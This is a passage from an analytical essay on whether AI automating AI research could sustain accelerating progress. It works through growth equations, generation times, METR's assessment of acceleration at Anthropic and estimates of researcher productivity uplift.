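Cunningham and colleagues quantify this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's combined score for a model's performance on many benchmarks. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the recent gain has been about 9 percent per point.

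The 15 percent comes from a pattern in Epoch AI's data and an assumption about algorithms. In the data, ten times as much training computing power goes with about 15 more ECI points, so one point takes roughly 15 percent more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so one point also takes roughly 15 percent better algorithms.

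The other input is r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. At r = 1, algorithms that are 15 percent better make further progress so much harder that keeping the same pace takes 15 percent more research effort. If the extra ECI point supplies more than that, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive. (The 15 percent is a continuous rate, which compounds to 17 percent over a full point.)

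The 9 percent comes from Anthropic's experience since February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one well-known trial found it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey reported in the system card (the technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

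### How firm the gap is

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They cite a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, those gains come to between 2 and 4 percent per point.

It also describes people's work, not research as a whole. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the rest is mostly computing power, making the staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point. The likely errors on this side of the comparison make the gap wider.

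The threshold is much less certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table below keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and varies only the rate of algorithmic improvement.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per ECI point (continuous rate) | Research gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training stage, small models | 42% | 790-fold |
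| 2.5-fold | Main training stage, largest models | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | Main training stage, used for the 15 percent | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | All improvements | 13% | 8.7-fold |
| 6.3-fold | Training efficiency, doubling every 4.5 months | 9% | 4.3-fold |
| 10-fold | All improvements | 7% | 3.2-fold |

Chan and colleagues use the 4.5-month doubling time to calculate how fast an explosion would go. At that rate, the threshold drops to almost exactly the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent models. A true fourfold gain in research productivity would be enough at the tenfold rate.

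That makes "9 is less than 15" a weaker result than it looks, though it doesn't mean a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the true gain was probably well below fourfold. If r were 1.7 instead of 1, most of the gap would disappear. Chan and colleagues cite this calculation when they say that automation hasn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, so their statement isn't independent confirmation of it.

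However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Counting this computing as research effort would make effort grow more than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out because they don't know how much money was involved and because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. The equation also assumes steady growth, and a hundredfold jump in one input violates that assumption.

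The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the return almost certainly rose during that time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the return over those nine would have been right at 15 percent. The staff were also reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A difference of two points would change the result by about one percentage point.

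### Short spurts and narrow gains

A self-improvement loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of building a model than with others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends.

As in the restaurant economy, the parts of the work that AI can't improve come to take up most of the effort, and further progress on the rest saves almost none of it. Progress also saves little when there is little room for improvement. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

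AI will probably bring the biggest gains in work where it can easily check its results, such as making a finished model run faster. Gains will probably be smaller in work where ideas are harder to test, such as the basic design of models. A company that sees rapid gains in the easily checked work could easily mistake them for the start of a lasting acceleration.

METR has some evidence on how soon such gains run out. Its researchers had an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, they estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 per 1 percent of speedup. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, then found almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run on one task. If it is typical, paying for more agent time won't replace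 human researchers for long, although more capable agents might get further before they stall.

The condition for acceleration also covers only the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms. The broad abilities that the economy pays for will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them as the loop continues. That might not happen if AI could learn to optimise code from automatic tests but needed scarce real-world data to learn medicine or management. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could improve broad abilities indirectly, by discovering a way for AI to learn any skill from far fewer examples.

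### Loops through money and hardware

The analysis so far assumes a fixed supply of computers. In reality, better AI earns more money, which buys more computers, which make AI better again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, gives a general method for calculating the combined effect of such feedback loops, including loops that are each too weak to produce accelerating growth alone but strong enough together. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

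Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to AI companies. With r at 1 and their generous 9 percent, the software loop supplies a little under 0.6 of the 1 needed for acceleration. The rest could come from money if each ECI point led companies to spend about 7 percent more on new training computers. That increase seems small, and counting extra computers for research would make the required increase even smaller.

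Nobody has measured this figure well. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund much of their spending based on what they expect AI to earn later. The loop is also slower because companies have to buy and install the machines before they benefit, so an acceleration that needed the extra 0.4 from hardware would proceed at the pace of construction.

### Numbers that companies could supply

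METR's *Notes*, a running list of its less formal research, includes a July 2026 commentary on the paper but no later version of the calculation. *Notes* also includes an argument by Thomas Kwa that is relevant to the 9 percent figure. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers gain more than twofold from coding agents alone. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 percent a point, so his argument makes the very low estimates less likely but doesn't bring the figure close to 15 percent.

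To update the threshold, outsiders would need to know how much computing power companies have used to train their models since 2024. Otherwise they can't separate better algorithms from bigger training runs, and the table above shows how much this distinction matters. They would also need the breakdown of research spending that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. The group found no data on how much of that spending goes to running AI for research. Total spending alone would help only with a suitable price index, because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries don't.

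Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. The survey would be inexpensive. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people whose job includes making decisions about staffing and computing power.

The 9 percent figure needs to be tested in an experiment. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others a model five ECI points behind, with the same staff and computers for each team. If each point raises progress by 9 percent, the teams with the newer model should make about 1.5 times as much progress as the others, compared with about 2.2 times at the 15 percent threshold. The company would have to measure progress by how much computation the teams' new methods save in training, since a team can merge a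 lot more code without getting closer to a better model.

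## Exponential, faster than exponential, or a vertical limit

If such an experiment showed that the loop was strong enough to accelerate, p in the growth equation would be above 1 and the curve would turn vertical. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a vertical limit. The equation leads to one because it assumes that the speed of improvement is always a fixed power of A.

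### Speeding up forever without turning vertical

Ord drops that assumption and lets the speed of improvement be any function of A, written f(A). Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually passes every fixed level. A vertical limit requires more than this. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is

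t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If this total is finite, the curve turns vertical at that date. Otherwise, A keeps growing but is finite at every date.

His main example of growth between the two is

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, which keeps rising as A grows, but very slowly. A grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. It would take infinite time to reach infinity, so there is no vertical limit.

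The table compares this with an exponential and a power law with p = 1.1. All three start at 10 and initially grow at a continuous rate of 35 percent a year.

| Year | Exponential | kA log A | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 58 | 137 | 68 |
| 10 | 331 | 37,000 | 740 |
| 15 | 1,900 | 6 billion | 17,000 |
| 20 | 11,000 | 8 × 10^20 | 1.7 million |
| 25 | 63,000 | 5 × 10^44 | 11 billion |
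| 28.6 | 220,000 | 10^77 | Infinite |

The p = 1.1 curve turns vertical after 28.6 years, but it overtakes the A log A curve only about 23 seconds before that. We can therefore infer little from a vertical limit about which of two curves is higher at any level that matters in practice.

Much earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) imagined computers producing all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If it grows with the square of knowledge, because there are more computers as well as better ones, the curve turns vertical. Moravec expected the region between these cases, which includes A log A, to be tame, but found it hard to analyse.

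After working out the A log A case, Ord discovered that Kurzweil had preferred it in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. Kurzweil didn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, and he thought long-run data on technology already showed doubly exponential growth.

Such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each gets slightly more done as A grows, because they can use one another's results. If each researcher's output rises with log A, their total output rises with A log A. But Ord admits that this case requires a narrow range of conditions. Duplicated work or harder ideas could easily make the feedback too weak, and he would treat the case as little more than a footnote if feedback were instantaneous.

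### Each trip round the loop takes time

Real feedback loops have a delay, whereas a differential equation treats every gain as feeding back at once. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, a step could last months, because somebody has to find the improvement, build it into a new system and start using that system.

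Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. If every trip takes six months, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gain per trip. The same is true if trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

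For A to reach infinity by a finite date, the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and the gains must add up without bound. Ord proves that these two conditions are also sufficient.

The table compares two loops that both start with an ability of 2. One squares its ability on every pass, and each pass takes six months. The other adds 1 on every pass, but each pass takes half as long as the one before.

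| Trips completed | Squaring loop: date | Squaring loop: ability | Adding loop: date | Adding loop: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4 | 6 months | 3 |
| 2 | 12 months | 16 | 9 months | 4 |
| 3 | 18 months | 256 | 10.5 months | 5 |
| 5 | 30 months | 4.3 billion | 11.6 months | 7 |
| 10 | 60 months | About 10^308 | 11.99 months | 12 |

The adding loop reaches infinity after 12 months, while the squaring loop never does. If the generation times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first six months and so on, the adding loop wouldn't reach infinity either, because the total time would grow without limit. It would finish 1,000 trips after about 45 months and a million after about 86. With the original generation times, the adding loop can still reach infinity if its gains shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough,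 but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never total more than 2.

The adding loop also shows why a vertical limit is a poor measure of danger. By the time its ability reaches 32, a trip takes 15 thousandths of a second. No known way of improving AI could come close to that speed, and if the trips stopped getting shorter well before then, the loop would have achieved very little. The squaring loop passes four billion in two and a half years without needing such speed.

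The squaring loop shows why a shrinking doubling time isn't enough to produce a vertical limit. Its first trip contains one doubling, which takes six months. The next contains two doublings, averaging three months each, and the one after that contains four, averaging six weeks each. The doubling time approaches zero, but every trip still adds six months to the total time.

A steadily rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a vertical limit either. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year and 80-million-fold in two years, but it would never become infinite.

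Nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether a curve will turn vertical, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every later level. Ord still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know whether the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

### How short a trip could be

The loops that could improve AI differ enormously in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the finest features on chips takes decades, finding a better way to train models takes months, and making a better scaffold takes seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to stall early because they change so little of the AI.

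*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the delays for three kinds of work. Training a leading model took about three months at the time of writing, though fine-tuning an existing model is much faster. Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing enough of the new chips to match the existing stock of chips would take roughly a year. New factories take years to build.

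Training time looks like the most obvious limit on how fast a loop that runs on software alone can go. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, argues that retraining would slow acceleration but not prevent it. A company can use a more efficient training method to build a better model, or to build an equally good one in less time. Davidson's best guess is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. One more doubling would halve the length of training runs, so the whole cycle would take six doublings, not five, to become twice as fast.

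Training has a larger effect if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. In one of Davidson's simulations, software reaches infinity after about five months if nobody has to retrain anything. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and about ten months if it lasts 30 days. (Part of this delay arises because retraining occupies half of the computers.)

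Both versions still reach infinity, but only because Davidson puts no lower limit on the delay. His simulation with retraining updates the AI continuously. His argument about five and six doublings assumes that companies can keep shortening a training run by spreading the work over many chips, and he says that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. If there is a shortest possible run, and each step of real progress requires a run, Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity. It doesn't rule out very fast growth, and Davidson notes that improvements that need no retraining might allow a fast takeoff anyway.

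In a sequence Ord finds plausible, progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential than the first, and finally levels off.

For example, suppose that each trip doubles ability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 10 percent shorter until trips last a month. Trips become that short after about nine years, when ability has risen roughly 17-million-fold. From then on, ability grows exponentially, doubling every month, or rising about 4,000-fold a year. But if ability can't rise more than a million-fold, growth stops before it reaches this exponential phase.

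Generation time is fairly easy to measure compared with intelligence. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main stage of training and for later training on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### How delay limits amplification

A delay also limits how quickly a loop can build on its own gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this with a reproduction number, R_AI, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Suppose AI becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. This lead makes later research more productive, but some of the benefit never gets through testing, training and deployment. Later research also gets harder. R_AI is the benefit that does get through, divided by the added difficulty. The lead grows with each trip round the loop if R_AI is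 above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related condition, but Burtsev's version makes the effect of the delay easier to see. With an R_AI of 1.5 and the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes, a small lead takes about 18 years to double at the slow pace of progress in his starting scenario. If research went 100 times as fast, the lead would double in about 13 months. No increase in the pace of research could bring this below about ten months, because the lead can grow at most 1.5-fold every half year.

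A loop whose lead takes 18 years to double is already self-amplifying, but nobody would notice it from a chart of progress. It is just as easy to mistake fast progress for self-amplification, because more money, researchers and computers can make progress very fast while R_AI stays below 1.

Burtsev simulates feedback of several strengths, with one threshold for broad human-level competence and another for ability well above it. Without feedback, an AI reaches them after 24 and 96 years. Feedback too weak to raise R_AI above 1 still cuts the gap between the thresholds from 72 years to 53. If R_AI peaks at about 1.06, the gap is 12 years, even though R_AI falls back below 1 well before the first threshold. If it peaks at about 5.3, the gap is less than half a year. That is shorter than one cycle of the feedback loop, so the AI crosses the whole gap on gains it made before the first threshold.

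These are illustrations, as Burtsev says, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback. The starting scenario is also questionable. He treats the 24 years from expert surveys as the time needed without any feedback, but the experts presumably allowed for some help from AI.

The amplification is temporary in every simulation. Burtsev assumes that current methods have a limit and that progress gets harder as AI approaches it, so R_AI eventually falls below 1. A new method could move the limit and start another burst.

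He also applies the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R_AI of 0.6 from its own work and gains as much from the other's. Neither could amplify its gains alone, but together they have an R_AI of 1.2. This supports Hanson's expectation that many organisations would share in a takeoff, provided they keep learning from one another. It also means a regulator who checked each laboratory separately could miss the feedback loop.

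### What A measures

All of this treats A as a number that can be measured directly. Chess ratings have already shown that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and every general measure of AI ability has this problem.

Burtsev takes a fixed set of tasks, measures the factor by which the cost of doing each one to a given standard has fallen, and averages the logarithms. If costs halve every year, his measure rises in a straight line. When a lead doubles on his scale, the corresponding cost ratio is squared. Exponential growth in his measure can therefore mean doubly exponential growth in the factor by which costs have fallen.

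The choice of scale therefore partly determines whether growth is faster than exponential, but it matters much less to whether growth turns vertical. When a quantity goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the test for a vertical limit has the same result for any two measures that can only go to infinity together.

Some measures go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9 percent it fails once in 1,000, and at 100 percent the number of tasks between failures is infinite. A chart of tasks between failures would show a vertical limit, while a chart of accuracy would show a line reaching 100 percent.

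METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete half the time, has a similar weakness. Ord points out that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work METR tests. The system could still learn more slowly than a person or lack a person's creativity, and another system might do much harder work with far less computing power.

Algorithmic efficiency, which economists usually choose, may have the same problem. Even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work where no program can check the answers. AI could therefore still be below human level at some tasks after an efficiency explosion has ended.

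### If growth stops early

Hardly anybody expects A to become infinite, and Ord thinks the shape of the curve matters less than people might suppose. In an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But Ord also warns in his paper that a constant tenfold speedup, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

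How far growth could go before it stops is very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that once AI can do all AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. It equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, with the effective computing power used for training growing about tenfold a year.

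The table shows how long different curves would take to cover that distance. In the accelerating rows, each tenfold gain takes 20 percent less time than the one before, so the curve would turn vertical if nothing stopped it.

| Path | Time to make six years' progress | Time to make 16 years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace throughout | 6 years | 16 years |
| Starts at the recent pace and accelerates | 3.7 years | 4.9 years |
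| Ten times the recent pace throughout | 7 months | 19 months |
| Starts at ten times the recent pace and accelerates | 4.4 months | 5.8 months |

The plain tenfold speedup finishes about three years before the curve that accelerates from the recent pace, even though only the accelerating curve is heading for a vertical limit. So the speedup when AI takes over can matter more than whether progress accelerates afterwards. If both paths start at ten times the recent pace, acceleration saves less than three months when the ceiling is low and more than 13 months when it is high.

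A minimum generation time would remove most of that time saving. On the fastest path, the last of the 16 tenfold gains takes little more than a day. If training and testing a new model made each tenfold gain take at least a month, that path would take about 16 months instead of six. That is only three months less than the path that never accelerates.

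## What measurements inside AI companies show so far

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, but people still direct most of the research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. This share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

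Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. AI therefore dominates the part of engineering that consists of writing code, but not yet the work of choosing what to try and getting a result without help.

Neither company's figures measure how fast research is going. In Bostrom's equation, a system can do most of the work of improving itself while progress is very slow. Benchmarks don't help much either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers. The systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can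 show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to collect such evidence. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, occupied the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

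*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of what Anthropic shared with it. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power it had used in training, its own estimates of algorithmic progress, and figures on staff, code and spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

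METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3. Those two numbers reflect METR's judgement of all the evidence, although some accounts present them as a confidence interval. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the statistical uncertainty in one index.

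The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analyzed the data in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, and METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores could be the better guide. It's also possible that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals.

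The measured acceleration depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The technical report for Haiku 5.5, another Claude model, put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

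Infobae also reports that METR gives two reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has probably improved most on those tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

METR doesn't seem to have set out to find this result. According to thezvi, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

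### A threshold at two

Whether the true figure is a little below or above two has practical consequences for Anthropic, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that capabilities be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI plausibly be the reason. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

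In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

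In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

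The uncertainty is too large to meaningfully distinguish a measured speedup of 1.97 from one of 2.03, and the feedback loop doesn't change in any special way at two. The threshold is useful for deciding when the company has to act, but passing it would not show that progress had begun to sustain its own acceleration.

### How much of it is AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If that share is right and the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and AI's share has grown since.

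The public can check only part of the reasoning. METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this acceleration by increasing the computing power it used for training faster than before. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but the acceleration could still have come from a better training method, more data, or more computers for experiments.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared growth curves for four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit used separate straight lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and they then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models. A new kind of model can therefore produce a lasting increase in the rate of progress on these measures even if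 AI does little of the research.

METR presumably considered such explanations, because it had Anthropic's records of what had improved and by how much. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing the present pace mostly to AI. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important conclusions depended on the missing information.

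ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up the research, though the exact amount is hard to state. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern if the details are as useful as he says, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

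METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its view changed several times as it got more information, and it isn't confident in the current one. Its assessment is some evidence that a shortage of experiments isn't about to stop Anthropic's progress, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI did all the research and the supply of computers stayed fixed.

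### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive.

AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods, which Anthropic sometimes calls compute multipliers because they have the same effect as a bigger computer. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units a year while computing power still supplies one, better methods have to supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

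Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so making the researchers more productive speeds up only part of the work. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and can replace each other to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1). On these assumptions, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

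The table gives the labour uplift for other elasticities, keeping the assumption that labour and experiments contribute equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift for research 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.89 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Cotra's step holds up fairly well across the lower three rows. If experiments limited research as tightly as in the top row, no amount of extra labour could double its speed. So if AI really has sped up Anthropic's research this much, either experiments limit it less tightly than that, or AI is also helping researchers get more from each experiment.

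Labour's share of research effort matters more. If that share is a third instead of half, the same speedup takes 8 to 27 times the labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra suggests that after several months the uplift might need to be around tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

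The results are most sensitive to this step. The table below assumes that methods previously improved threefold a year and now improve 2.5 times as fast, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. As before, r is the returns to research.

| Months at the faster pace | Uplift if ideas don't get harder | Uplift if r = 2 | Uplift if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
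| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 12 | 6 | 32 | 170 |

A tenfold productivity gain is about right if AI has driven the faster pace for roughly three months. If AI had driven it for the whole year since October 2025, Anthropic's staff would need to be 32 or even 170 times as productive, which nobody claims. Perhaps AI became the main cause only recently, as METR's remark about late 2025 suggests. Otherwise, ideas have been getting harder to find more slowly than most estimates of r imply, or the benchmark scores overstate Anthropic's progress.

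Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A team of ten would get less done than one such researcher, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work as one. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

The picture illustrates well how large a tenfold uplift is, but not how the work gets done. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, so they still read, discuss and decide at human speed. Such assistance can make a researcher ten times as productive only if it saves nearly all the time that their other work used to take.

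### Why "twelve times as productive" is weak evidence

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about twelvefold, close to the derived figure of tenfold. The Indian Express reports that this was the average among users of the most capable internal model, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The agreement means less than it seems to, because the derivation gives anything from about four to well over a hundred depending on the assumptions, and many possible answers from staff would fall in that range. The staff's answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Infobae, METR considered them very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

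METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and the wording and level of detail of the questions, and cited its earlier research in which people had trouble judging how much AI helped them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut the time they needed by 20 percent, when it had increased it by 19 percent.

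Participants in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their twelvefold estimate would become eightfold, which is still enormous. But the trial tested tools from early 2025, and there is no reason to expect the same size of error when people use much better tools for different work.

Reported productivity gains also depend on what people count as work. An engineer might plausibly produce twelve times as many charts, tests and small programs, most of which would not have been worth making by hand. It is much harder to believe that people in most jobs could do all their work twelve times as fast, because they would have to finish an old hour's work, including the meetings and the thinking, in five minutes. An engineer could therefore honestly report a twelvefold gain in output while the research moved forward twice as fast, or hardly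 any faster.

The rise in reported uplift may be better evidence than its level, because some of the exaggeration would cancel out if people exaggerated to the same degree each time. But reported uplift should also rise if the pace of progress is steady. Under the assumptions of the last table, uplift has to double about every five months when r is 2, and every two and a half months when r is 1, just to keep progress at its new rate. The reported doubling within a few months is in that range, so even if the reports are accurate, they don't show that progress is still accelerating.

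### The sceptics' measurements

In September, before METR published its assessment, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop is much too weak for takeoff. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he says that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

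Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration and argued that companies need exponentially more resources to keep progress at the same pace. Better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. This fits the arithmetic above, because if each improvement makes the next one harder, AI can contribute a great deal to research while the rate of progress stays the same.

The public record supported this view at the time. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the best score on its index had been rising fast but at a steady rate, about 14 points a year, since September 2024.

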